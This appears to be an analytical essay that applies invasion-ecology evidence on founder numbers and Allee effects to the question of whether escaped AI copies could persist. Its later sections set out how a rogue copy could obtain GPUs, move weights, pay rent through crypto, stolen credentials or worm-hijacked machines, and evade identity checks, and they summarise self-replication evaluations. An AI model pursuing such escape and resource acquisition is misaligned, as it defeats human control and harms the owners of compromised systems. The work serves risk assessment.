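The formula that linked rates per introduction to rates per species also applies to repeated escapes. If each escape independently has a chance p of establishing a persistent population, the probability that at least one of k escapes does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 10 per cent, this probability passes 50 per cent after 7 escapes and 90 per cent after 22. When p is 1 per cent, it passes those levels after 69 and 230 escapes. A low chance per escape therefore tends to delay a persistent population, but doesn't make one unlikely if escapes keep happening.

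Curtis and colleagues calculate that a community of 10¹⁸ bacteria produces about 3 × 10¹⁴ mutants a day, each starting as a single cell, so events with a tiny probability per mutant can happen every day. Larger animals get far fewer tries, but repetition seems to matter for them too. Veltman and colleagues analysed 496 deliberate introductions of 79 bird species to New Zealand, and *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* reports that repeated introduction was the best predictor of establishment.

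The calculation changes if we are unsure of p, the chance that a single escape succeeds. Suppose we think it equally likely that p is 20 per cent, because suitable machines are easy to find, and that it is zero, because there are none. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in seven tries falls from 52 per cent to 40, and it never passes 50 however many tries there are. Each failure is also evidence that p is zero. After seven failures, the chance that the eighth escape succeeds is about 3.5 per cent. That inference would be risky for AI, because the eighth copy may be a much more capable model than the first seven.

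Repeated escapes can also maintain a population that can't sustain itself. Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues (2011) point out in *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions* that a steady supply of arrivals occasionally keeps such a population large enough to do real harm. In the birth-death model, if founders arrive at rate a and the birth rate b is below the death rate d, the population levels off at an average of a/(d − b). With one AI escape a month, copies that last a month on average and an R of 0.9, that average is ten copies. Someone who counted them once a month might mistake them for an established population.

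### One large group or many small ones

In the birth-death model, it makes no difference whether ten founders arrive together or separately. Either way, the population dies out only if all ten lines fail, so at R = 1.2 the chance of success is 84 per cent. An experiment with *Daphnia* (water fleas) had a similar result. *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012) reports that the number of introductions multiplied by their size predicted well whether the populations persisted, and that including the two separately did not significantly improve the prediction.

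When founders in the same place share the same risks, many small introductions are more likely to succeed than one large one. Suppose each place has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that kills every newcomer. Ten founders who arrive together in one place then succeed 42 per cent of the time. If one goes to each of ten places, each founder has only about an 8 per cent chance, but at least one succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Spreading arrivals over time can have the same effect. Ricciardi and colleagues note that frequent introductions make it more likely that a species arrives when conditions are good.

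The advantage reverses if individuals do badly alone, as they do under an Allee effect. If a lone founder's chance of success falls from 17 per cent to 1 per cent while that of a group of ten stays at 84 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten separate arrivals succeeds is less than 10 per cent.

Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested how the number of introductions affects establishment in red flour beetles. They introduced 20 beetles to a new habitat, either all at once or in two, four or five equal batches in successive generations, and followed the populations for seven generations. Populations introduced in more, smaller batches were generally more likely to establish. Random changes in habitat quality did not alter the chance of establishment, which is surprising if several batches help by spreading the risk. The populations also did better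 than the team's simulations predicted, and Koontz and colleagues suspect a genetic cause because the simulations left out evolution. The females had already mated when they arrived, which removed one of the usual disadvantages of a small group.

Other studies that Koontz and colleagues review had different results. When Sinclair and Arnott introduced a fixed total number of a small, shrimp-like crustacean, one large introduction led to better survival than several small ones. In simulations of bird invasions by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn, a single large release always did best, even in a very unstable environment. Drolet and Locke found in their simulations that many small introductions did better unless there were Allee effects, in which case they did worse. The question is also unsettled in biological control. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes rules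 of thumb from models of insect releases, which recommend either a few large releases or many small ones.

Ten AI copies that escape together from one company will probably have the same weaknesses and may run on the same provider's machines. Ten escapes from different companies over a year would be harder to stop with one measure, so they would be the greater risk unless copies need each other's help to survive.

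### Experiments with different numbers of founders

The best overall test is a meta-analysis by Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*. They started from about 3,000 papers and kept 56 that had measured how success depends on the number of individuals or introductions. Populations with more founders established more often, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The effect's size did not depend on whether a study used experiments or historical records, and the team found no sign that journals had published only positive results.

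Eleven of the studies were experiments with raw data on which populations survived. In these, increasing the number of founders tenfold multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. For example, if ten founders succeed 20 per cent of the time, a hundred would succeed about 74 per cent of the time. The chance of success rose most steeply between 10 and 100 individuals. Cassey and colleagues conclude that border controls must reduce numbers to single figures before failure becomes likely, and that some small groups succeed even then.

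That steep range is hard to explain with the birth-death model. For 30 founders to succeed half the time, R would have to be about 1.02. With an R of 2, five founders would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and going from 10 founders to 100 would make almost no difference. Either introduced animal populations typically grow very little at first, or small groups fail for reasons beyond individual bad luck. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) gives two other causes, Allee effects and differences between locations, and provides equations relating founder numbers to success.

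The experiments are an imperfect guide to AI copies. They used animals, many of which need a mate, and a population counted as established if it still existed after a fixed period, sometimes only a few generations. In the full set of studies, the number of founders mattered less for plants. Cassey and colleagues suggest this may be because many successful alien plants can reproduce without a partner. An AI copy can too, so plants may be the better comparison.

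In one of the more realistic experiments, Britton and Gozlan (2013, *How many founders for a biological invasion?*) put different numbers of topmouth gudgeon, a small and highly invasive fish, into replicated ponds and followed them for three breeding seasons. It took 11 pairs to raise the chance of establishment above 95 per cent, but some groups of one to five pairs also succeeded. If we treat each pair as one founder in the formula, 95 per cent at 11 pairs corresponds to an R of about 1.3, which gives a single pair a 24 per cent chance of establishing.

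Populations grew rapidly only if they had started with more than 25 pairs. One introduction worked as well as several, but all the repeated introductions were above the 11-pair threshold, so the experiment didn't test whether repetition helps very small groups. Britton and Gozlan also chose one of the world's most invasive fish, so an average species would probably need more pairs.

### The dispute over bird introductions

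Birds have by far the best historical records, and for years researchers cited them as evidence that the number of founders matters most to whether an introduction succeeds. Moulton and Cropper (2019) argued in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* that introductions fail for many reasons, such as the wrong species, the wrong place or poor handling, and that the records can't support a claim about the number of founders.

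Their main complaint was that the records add up releases over many years. Managers often released more game birds into established populations to please hunters, so a species could have a huge release total because it had already succeeded. A database of introductions by Sol and colleagues lists more than four million common pheasants.

Moulton and Cropper reanalysed the 832 introductions in that database for which the number of birds is known. They first looked at the 227 smallest, with 2 to 10 birds, because a shortage of founders should matter most there. The success rate did not rise with the number of birds released. It was 27 per cent for releases of two birds and 24 per cent for releases of ten. They then sorted all 832 into 38 size classes, calculated the success rate in each and again found no significant trend. A standard logistic regression on the individual releases did find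 a significant positive effect, but they set that result aside because they thought the data violated the regression's assumptions.

Their published counts can also be grouped more coarsely.

| Birds released | Introductions | Established | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

A 2020 reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, came from researchers who had published some of the criticized work, so neither side was neutral. It identified a statistical error in the analysis of the 38 classes. Some classes contained only four introductions and one contained 227, and Moulton and Cropper had not weighted them correctly. Their margin of error for the largest class ran from below zero to almost 100 per cent, when it should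 have been 23 to 34 per cent. With the correct weights, the same 38 classes show a clear positive effect.

The reply then analysed the introductions one by one. In a simple regression, releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4. In an analysis that accounted for the type of bird and the location, the same increase multiplied the odds by 2.6. The second estimate is larger partly because people released game birds in large numbers, but game birds establish less often than other birds, so the raw data hide the benefit of releasing more birds.

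The reply addresses the problem of accumulated totals by citing earlier work in which the number of birds still predicted success when there was only one release. This is a good answer, and experiments in which researchers set the number of founders avoid the problem entirely. The reply refutes the claim that the number of founders makes no difference.

The flat success rate for the smallest releases is harder to dismiss. According to the reply, 2 to 10 birds is too narrow a range, at the bottom of an S-shaped curve where success is consistently low. But the rate was 28 per cent, which is not very low. In the birth-death model with an R of 1.2, success would rise from 31 per cent for two birds to 84 per cent for ten. A flat rate makes more sense if a minority of releases put a suitable species in a suitable place, where two birds were often enough, and most of the others would have failed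 even with ten. Unrecorded failures may also have inflated the 28 per cent figure, since the loss of a pair is easier to overlook than the loss of a flock.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In the reply's own model, the number of birds accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the location brings the total to 48 per cent. The reply also cites a global analysis by Redding and colleagues in which the number of birds was the most important single factor, but the characteristics of the location together explained more. *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan 2016), a study of dung beetle introductions, argues that the effect of the number released depends on the location.

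A large number of founders can't make up for an unsuitable location. Moulton and Cropper mention the chukar, a partridge that people released in very large numbers in the United States, including 85,000 birds in Minnesota, but that failed to establish in any of the eastern states.

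## Population thresholds and invasions that began with one founder

The birth-death formula gives a lone founder the same prospects as each member of a large group. For many animals, this overestimates the founder's chances because of the Allee effect, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. The effect is named after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived better when there were more of them in the tank. If the effect is strong enough, a lone founder almost always fails. But genetic evidence traces at least two recent invasions to one female, or very nearly so. These cases are the best biological support for the claim that one escape is enough.

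### Why small groups can do worse

The most obvious cause is that most animals have to find a mate. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009) point out in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* that this is especially hard for insects in a new colony. Males wander off in search of females, and no males arrive from elsewhere to replace them.

Defence can also depend on numbers. The larvae of one pine sawfly live in groups and regurgitate resin when disturbed, which probably deters attackers better when many do it together. Even animals that don't defend themselves are safer in large populations if their predators can eat only a limited number. For example, if the mice in a wood eat 50 moth pupae a season, a colony of 60 pupae loses five-sixths of them, while a colony of 1,000 loses a twentieth.

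Some species have to feed in groups, such as bark beetles that can overcome a tree's defences only by attacking in large numbers. US port inspectors intercepted one such species, a spruce bark beetle, 286 times between 1985 and 2001, but it had not established itself in North America when Tobin and colleagues wrote. They think the need for mass attack is a likely reason. Small groups may also suffer from inbreeding.

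Animals in a sparse population compete less for food, which can make up for these disadvantages. If it doesn't, the result is an Allee effect. A weak Allee effect slows a small population's growth without stopping it, so a lone founder has worse odds but can still succeed. A strong one makes the population shrink unless it starts above the threshold.

### Just below and just above the threshold

A common equation for a strong Allee effect is:

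dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size, dN/dt is its rate of change, A is the threshold and K is the largest population the environment can support. The constant r scales the rate of change, and a very sparse population shrinks at a per-capita rate close to r. Below A, the first bracket is negative and the population shrinks towards zero. Between A and K, both brackets are positive and the population grows. Above K, the second bracket is negative and the population shrinks back towards K.

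*Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* (Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues, 2006) estimated both limits for the spongy moth (formerly gypsy moth), a Eurasian forest pest that has spread across eastern North America. A was about 17 moths per trap and K about 687. For simplicity, let r be 1 per year.

A population that starts at 15 moths per trap, just below the threshold, shrinks at first at a rate of only 12 per cent a year. The decline speeds up as the moths become scarcer, reaching a rate of 70 per cent a year at 5 per trap. The population falls from 15 to 1 per trap in just under five years.

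A population that starts at 19 moths per trap initially grows at 11 per cent a year. At 38 per trap the rate is 117 per cent, and the population reaches half of K after about two years and four months. The later growth is faster than a moth that breeds once a year could achieve, so the equation predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

The threshold also means defenders don't have to kill every individual. If a treatment kills 80 per cent of a population of 50 moths per trap, the remaining 10 per trap are below the threshold and will tend to die out unaided. *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species* (Liebhold and Bascompte, 2003) fitted a model with an Allee effect and chance to records of isolated spongy moth colonies. In the simulations, killing more than 80 per cent of a colony easily eradicated it as long as its numbers were fairly low.

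The equation leaves out chance. In reality, some groups just below the threshold survive by luck, and some just above it die out. The probability of establishment is therefore low for very small groups, rises steeply around the threshold and levels off for large ones. This could explain the steep rise in success that Cassey and colleagues found.

### Colonies of the spongy moth

Ecologists widely cited Allee effects as a cause of extinctions and failed invasions before anyone had critically evaluated how strong or common the effects are, according to *The Evidence for Allee Effects* (2009), a review of 91 studies of wild animals. The spongy moth is probably the best-measured case. Traps baited with the females' scent catch males even when moths are very scarce, so American foresters have records of both failed and successful colonies.

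In Washington State, where the moth has not established, traps detected 192 possible colonies between 1974 and 1996. Without treatment, 162 of them (84 per cent) died out, 123 within a year of detection. Tobin and colleagues compared Washington's failure rates with those in three regions at the edge of the moth's range.

| Moths per trap at first | Washington | Wisconsin | Illinois, Indiana, Ohio | West Virginia, Virginia, North Carolina |
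|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 80% | 21% | 49% | 36% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| 9–10 | 0% | 11% | 28% | 23% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 17% |

The overall failure rate of 84 per cent is higher than any figure in the Washington column, so that column probably counts only colonies that had disappeared by the following year. Colonies at the edge of the range failed less often, perhaps because moths from the nearby infested area kept joining them. Whitmire and Tobin (2006), in *Persistence of invading gypsy moth populations in the United States*, found that neither the moth's preferred trees nor land use seemed to influence whether colonies persisted. They suggest that the Allee effect itself varies from region to region.

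These figures may exaggerate how often colonies die out, because a few moths can survive unnoticed between traps. In US surveys from 2000 to 2010, finer grids of traps around small new colonies showed that about 53 per cent persisted into the next year. Without them, the apparent figure would have been about 16 per cent. Some of the 192 "colonies" in Washington may also have been only a few stray males.

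A high failure rate among small colonies isn't enough to demonstrate an Allee effect, since small groups are also the most vulnerable to bad luck. Johnson and colleagues found better evidence by comparing densities from one year to the next, using more than 100,000 traps a year. Populations below about 17 moths per trap were more likely to shrink than to grow. That many males in each trap means far more moths in the surrounding woods, probably too many for individual bad luck to explain the decline. Tobin and colleagues describe later work in which the threshold varied from 2 to 21 moths per trap, depending on region and year. The moth spread fastest when the threshold was low, and its range sometimes shrank when the threshold was high.

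Experiments suggest that mating is the main problem. In North America, female spongy moths can't fly, so males have to find them by scent. Researchers tethered unmated females to trees for 24 hours and found that few mated where males were scarce, while almost all did where males were common. Foresters now drop flakes of synthetic scent from aircraft so that males can't locate females. The flakes don't kill moths, but sparse colonies die out after the treatment.

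The spongy moth's whole North American invasion began with a few egg masses that Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French lithographer, brought to Medford, Massachusetts, in 1869. Larvae apparently escaped when a storm tore the netting in his backyard, and he hunted down as many as he could. More than a century later, the moth's genetic diversity in North America was still extremely low. But even one egg mass is a group of founders. It can hold about 300 eggs, and the moths that hatch from it grow up close together at about the same time, which makes it easier for them to find mates.

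### The marbled crayfish

Marbled crayfish are all female and reproduce without mating, from unfertilised eggs that develop into genetic copies of the mother. The species first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and people have since released it in many parts of Europe. It reached Madagascar around 2005, according to *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*, and has spread over about 100,000 square kilometres there. The Global Invasive Species Database's *Species profile Procambarus virginalis* (2026) lists the crayfish's ability to found a viable population from a single individual as one of the major threats it poses.

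Geneticists inferred from the animals' genetic similarity that the species had a single founder. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* compared mitochondrial genomes, a small set of genes that animals normally inherit only from their mothers. Crayfish from Madagascar, a German lake and two laboratory lineages had identical sequences. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, then sequenced the whole genomes of animals from ten European populations. They found about a tenth as many differences as other researchers had found among water fleas that reproduce by cloning, probably because the crayfish species is so young.

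The marbled crayfish's parent species is the slough crayfish of Florida and southern Georgia, which reproduces sexually. *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* (Gutekunst, Maiakovska and colleagues, 2021) tested 92 wild slough crayfish from 23 places and found no marbled crayfish among them. The closest relatives came from the Everglades. Gutekunst and colleagues think a recent founding by a single animal is a reasonable explanation for the clone's uniformity.

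This evidence concerns the ancestor of the whole species. It can't show how many animals founded the population in a particular lake, because ten released crayfish would leave the same genetic traces as one. The original founder's descendants also multiplied in aquariums, where people fed them and protected them from predators, before any reached the wild. The crayfish is therefore stronger evidence that a clone can flourish than that a single animal released into a lake will found a population.

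Still, a lone marbled crayfish has several advantages besides not needing a mate. Maiakovska and colleagues assumed in their growth model that each one has about 200 offspring a year, so if just 1 per cent survived, a lone founder would have two successors within a year. They estimated that a nine-hectare German lake held 192,000 marbled crayfish, give or take 67,000.

The species also tolerates very different habitats, including lakes, rice fields and coastal swamps in Madagascar, despite having almost no genetic variation. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* argues that the animals probably adapt by changing which genes are active.

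Marbled crayfish may also face fewer obstacles outside Florida. Gutekunst and colleagues found two slough crayfish in the Everglades with three sets of chromosomes, like marbled crayfish. These two were probably sterile, but the team also considers it possible that self-cloning crayfish occasionally arise in the Everglades and fail to persist because of competitors or local conditions absent elsewhere.

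### The Asian hornet in France

An Asian hornet queen needs to mate, but she can do so before she travels. *Predicting the spread of the Asian hornet (Vespa velutina) following its incursion* explains that queens mate at the end of summer, hibernate, and found nests alone the next spring. The species probably reached south-western France in 2004 in a shipment of Chinese pottery.

*Reconstructing the invasion and the demographic history of the yellow-legged hornet* traced the origin of the French population by comparing hornets from Asia and France, using one mitochondrial gene and 22 stretches of nuclear DNA that vary between individuals. Native populations were highly diverse, but the French one had lost much of that diversity, which is typical of a population with very few founders. Its most probable source was an area between the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Korea's invasive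 population had also lost diversity and probably came from a separate introduction.

The number of versions of a nuclear marker sets a minimum number of founders. A queen carries two versions, and a male, which develops from an unfertilised egg, carries one. A queen with one mate can therefore bring at most three versions into a country, and a queen with four mates up to six. The study also examined colonies and found that queens mate with several males, which is very rare in this family of wasps. It concludes that "very few or possibly only one" such queen started the invasion.

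Later researchers have been less cautious about claiming a single founder. *Invasion genetics of the Asian hornet Vespa velutina nigrithorax in Southern Europe* describes the French population as originating from one queen. Its data show that hornets from France colonised Spain, Portugal and Italy, with no sign of further introductions from Asia. But two or three sister queens in the same shipment could leave almost the same genetic pattern as one, so a single founder is likely but not certain.

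Because the queen arrived already mated, her lineage didn't need to find mates until her offspring were numerous. According to *Managing incursions of Vespa velutina nigrithorax in the UK*, a queen produces about 6,000 hornets on average, and a French colony produces up to 350 new queens in autumn. If 1 per cent of those 350 founded successful nests, one nest would become three or four within a year. The new queens would have had to mate with brothers or half-brothers, but the loss of genetic variety did not prevent rapid spread. The hornet may also have found easier prey, since European honey bees had never encountered it. In Asia, strong colonies of Eastern honey bees can withstand its attacks because they have evolved ways to avoid it.

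### Failed founders leave few records

Geneticists studied these animals because their descendants had become pests. A queen that died during her first winter in France would have left no descendants to sequence. Kanarek and Webb, in *Allee effects, adaptive evolution, and invasion success*, quote the ecologist Charles Elton's 1958 remark that for every successful invasion there are "enormously more invasions that never happen, or fail quite soon".

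In *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, Simberloff (2009) notes that most invasions begin with few individuals. This could be true even if small groups usually fail, because they may arrive far more often than large ones. Suppose 1,000 lone founders arrive, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and ten groups of 100 arrive, each with an 80 per cent chance. On average, ten lone founders and eight groups succeed, so more than half of the successful invasions begin with one founder even though 99 per cent of lone founders fail.

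Some marbled crayfish that failed to establish a population were still recorded, because people noticed them before they disappeared. Martin (2010) reported one in the German state of Saxony, and a search of the site found no others. Most published records from European waters at that time were of single animals, and Martin knew of no established population. He suggested that the main obstacle might be the high temperature the species needs to develop and reproduce well.

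Maiakovska and colleagues later confirmed 15 stable populations in nine European countries. They also found reports of single animals or groups that had appeared only briefly, which they left out of their genetic study. Nobody knows how many crayfish people have released, so we can't calculate a success rate. But it seems even an animal that can reproduce alone often fails to establish a population.

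### Which traits let one founder suffice

The marbled crayfish and the Asian hornet share four advantages. A founder can reproduce without finding a mate after it arrives, it can have hundreds of offspring, it copes with new surroundings, and it may meet less resistance there than at home.

A comparison with the spongy moth suggests that the first advantage, reproducing without a mate, matters most. The moth lays hundreds of eggs and can feed on more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub, and its specialist enemies often lag behind as it spreads. But most of the small colonies in Washington died out, probably in large part because adults couldn't find mates. The crayfish that disappeared from European waters suggest that being able to reproduce without a mate is still not enough if conditions are wrong.

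An AI copy needs no mate, and its lineage can't suffer from inbreeding because exact copying doesn't bring harmful genes together. Two of the usual causes of an Allee effect are therefore absent, so the marbled crayfish is a better comparison for a lone AI copy than the spongy moth. A copy could still face a different threshold if it needs more hardware or income to keep running than it can obtain alone.

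## What an escaped copy needs to keep running

An escaped AI copy needs continued access to a machine that can hold its weights and run them fast enough to be useful. If it rents the machine, it has to pay every day. Several copies together may be able to afford a machine that one copy can't, but whether this means a population needs a minimum number of copies to persist depends mostly on the size of the model and who pays for the hardware.

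### Memory and rent

A model runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, preferably that of a GPU. The space they take up is simple to calculate:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits (2 bytes), but anyone with the files can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and usually lowers quality somewhat. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, 30 at 8 bits and 15 at 4 bits. Air and colleagues give 119 gigabytes for their 122-billion-parameter model, which is about one byte per parameter.

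The host machine also needs memory for the text the model is working on, so the weights can't fill all of it. Air and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with up to 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so the sizes used here are assumptions. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that copy only their text files, uses 500 billion parameters as a conservative figure. A high guess might be 10 trillion. The table combines these sizes with median rental prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 is a newer data-centre GPU than the A100.

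| Model | Weights | Hardware | Rent per day | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | 15 GB | 1 RTX 4090 | $12 | 2 minutes |
| 30 billion, 16 bits | 60 GB | 1 A100 (80 GB) | $47 | 8 minutes |
| 122 billion, about 8 bits | 119 GB | 2 H100s | $188 | 16 minutes |
| 500 billion, 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | $1,505 | 2 hours |
| 10 trillion, 4 bits | 5,000 GB | 80 H100s | $7,526 | 11 hours |

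The last two rows assume whole servers with eight GPUs each and some room for working memory. All the rents are approximate. Sarı's A100 price mixes 40- and 80-gigabyte cards, and the larger card probably costs more. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in the same week of October. But a twofold error would matter little, because the frontier models in the table cost 30 to 160 times as much to run as the 30-billion-parameter model on an A100.

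An escaped copy can't count on GPU rents falling. Sarı's median hourly rent for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Self-replication has still become cheaper, because smaller models can now do it. In tests by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded as often as GPT-5.4.

A copy with enough money may still be unable to rent a machine. Of the H100 offers in Sarı's catalogue on 5 November, only 30 per cent were marked as available, compared with 57 per cent for the RTX 4090. These are shares of listings, some of unknown status, so they don't show how many GPUs were free. Still, a copy that needs 80 H100s at once will probably find it much harder to move to new hardware than one that needs a single RTX 4090.

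### Speed

A copy that fits on a machine may still run too slowly to be useful. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the processor has to read every weight it uses from memory. An A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can produce at most about 37 tokens a second when it works on one task. An ordinary desktop computer without a suitable GPU might read 50 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the same model would produce fewer than four tokens a second, even with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

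Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Air and colleagues also tested, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. The same desktop could in theory run it at about 33 tokens a second, but would still need enough memory to hold all 35 billion parameters.

A slow copy earns little, but it may not need to earn anything if it doesn't pay for the hardware it runs on. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models could soon spread even across devices like cheap Android TV boxes, with a doubling time of days.

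A frontier model can't be shrunk to fit such devices, so it has to be split across many machines that pass intermediate results to one another. Suppose a model with 10 trillion parameters runs on 20 servers and passes on about 32 kilobytes per token. A data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second could carry 30,000 tokens a second, which is plenty. But if each server were in a different place, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each, every token would take about a second and a 1,000-token answer would take 17 minutes.

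Scattered machines also fail more often. At 4 bits, the same model would need at least 209 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. If each card is online 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 209 are online together only 12 per cent of the time. Spare machines would help, but the copy would have to find and keep those too. An escaped frontier model therefore needs something close to a data centre, whose owner may notice the extra use when checking the bills. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, who thinks it isn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to replicate itself, because it needs too many resources.

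### Moving the weights

Moving the weights is quick on a fast connection. In tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, including the break-in and the installation. On a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, though, the 60-gigabyte model would take 13 hours to send, and the 5,000-gigabyte model would take 46 days.

A copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to upload its weights to a new host. In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, without anyone suggesting it. The new host then needs only a decent download speed. Stolen weights have no public source unless someone publishes them, so the first transfer has to leave the developer's network, where the developer has the best chance of noticing it.

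### Paying for machines, or not paying

To pay rent, a copy needs a way to earn money and a way to spend it. Cryptocurrency would make the spending easier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an agent able to acquire cryptocurrency is practically able to acquire resources in general, because it can easily swap the coins for goods and services. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, describes a scenario in which an escaped agent pays for computing with rewards companies offer for reporting security flaws.

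There is little evidence on how much an agent could earn. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that try to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new crypto tokens and job applications. Many fail and some succeed, but the essay cautions that separating fact from hype is very hard, partly because some people make money by selling guides to making money with agents. According to the essay, agents will probably be competitive because they can work for much less than a human. That advantage would disappear wherever legally operated agents offer the same work.

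A copy can avoid paying for computing by running on machines it has taken over. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that runs open-weight models on its victims' computers. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for such a worm outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, because few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

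Stolen accounts are another form of unpaid access. According to the security company GajShield, attackers stole a key to METR's account with an AI provider and used about $600,000 of credits. The same sum would rent 35 A100s for a year. As far as anyone has reported, the thieves were people, but the case shows how much computing one stolen credential can provide before someone stops the theft.

### What models could and couldn't do in 2025

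The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of these steps separately in *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025. *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting a copy to run on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping long-term access to the machines. AISI used simulated versions of services such as payment processors where it could.

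The seven models in the first round were good at tasks with clear interfaces. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a server of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged document. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

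On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts meets it. An escaped copy may get only one attempt at some steps, for instance if a failed identity check gets its account blocked.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, while two models passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI thought they were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in order without being caught.

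Installing a copy on an easy target is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of an open-weight model in 81 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Getting weights past a developer's defences is necessary only if the lineage starts with stolen weights. AISI expected the identity check to become easier to pass as image generators improved, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence that the check would stop a current model.

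Upkeep is the step with the least new evidence. Air and colleagues stopped their longest chain after three copies and less than three hours, too soon for a bill to arrive or an owner to restart the machine. A copy that lasts for months will have to cope with expired passwords, full disks, software updates and lost hosts. It can save money by renting spare capacity, which in Sarı's data costs about 46 per cent less than the normal price for GPUs like the A100. But the provider can take the machine back at any time, so the saving is only worthwhile if the copy can restart elsewhere without help.

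*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests testing whether an agent can set itself up on a hosting service and stay active there for a week. This would usefully add to the existing tests, but a persistent population would have to last a year. The test would also be more informative if someone tried to remove the agent.

### Can sellers shut out rogue buyers?

Even with money, a rogue agent of the kind in METR's 2024 threat model has to get GPUs, keep them running and avoid the people who want to shut it down. People disagree about whether any of these obstacles would stop it.

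Sceptics concede that it is hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but they think it is fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on computing, because sellers can check who their customers are. They also argue that any operation large enough to matter would be noticeable, and that the agents would become easier to catch as it grew.

Defenders of the threat model reply that many untracked GPUs, including gaming cards, are already in circulation. Agents could get people to buy or rent hardware for them, and some countries would keep their rules lax to attract business. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, finding one group wouldn't expose the others. Governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks completely, even with great effort.

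The two sides are closer than they seem. The defenders say only that it might be hard to shut down every rogue copy, not that the copies could get 5 per cent of the world's GPUs or compete with a well-funded company. The sceptics' case is mainly about keeping their numbers small. The defenders' claim is the one that matters for persistence, since a dozen copies that replace their losses would be enough.

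How well identity checks work also depends on the size of the model. Checking anyone who rents several eight-GPU servers at once would seriously hinder a stolen frontier model, but identity checks would probably fail to stop a model that runs on one A100 or a gaming card. Sarı's index alone covers 75 providers, and a copy needs only one with lax checks.

Rogue copies that earn money to cover their own costs also compete with legal agents, and they have extra expenses, such as fees to middlemen and higher prices from sellers who don't check who is buying. Unless a rogue copy is better at the work, it will make less profit on each job, so it may have to turn to fraud and other work that legal companies refuse.

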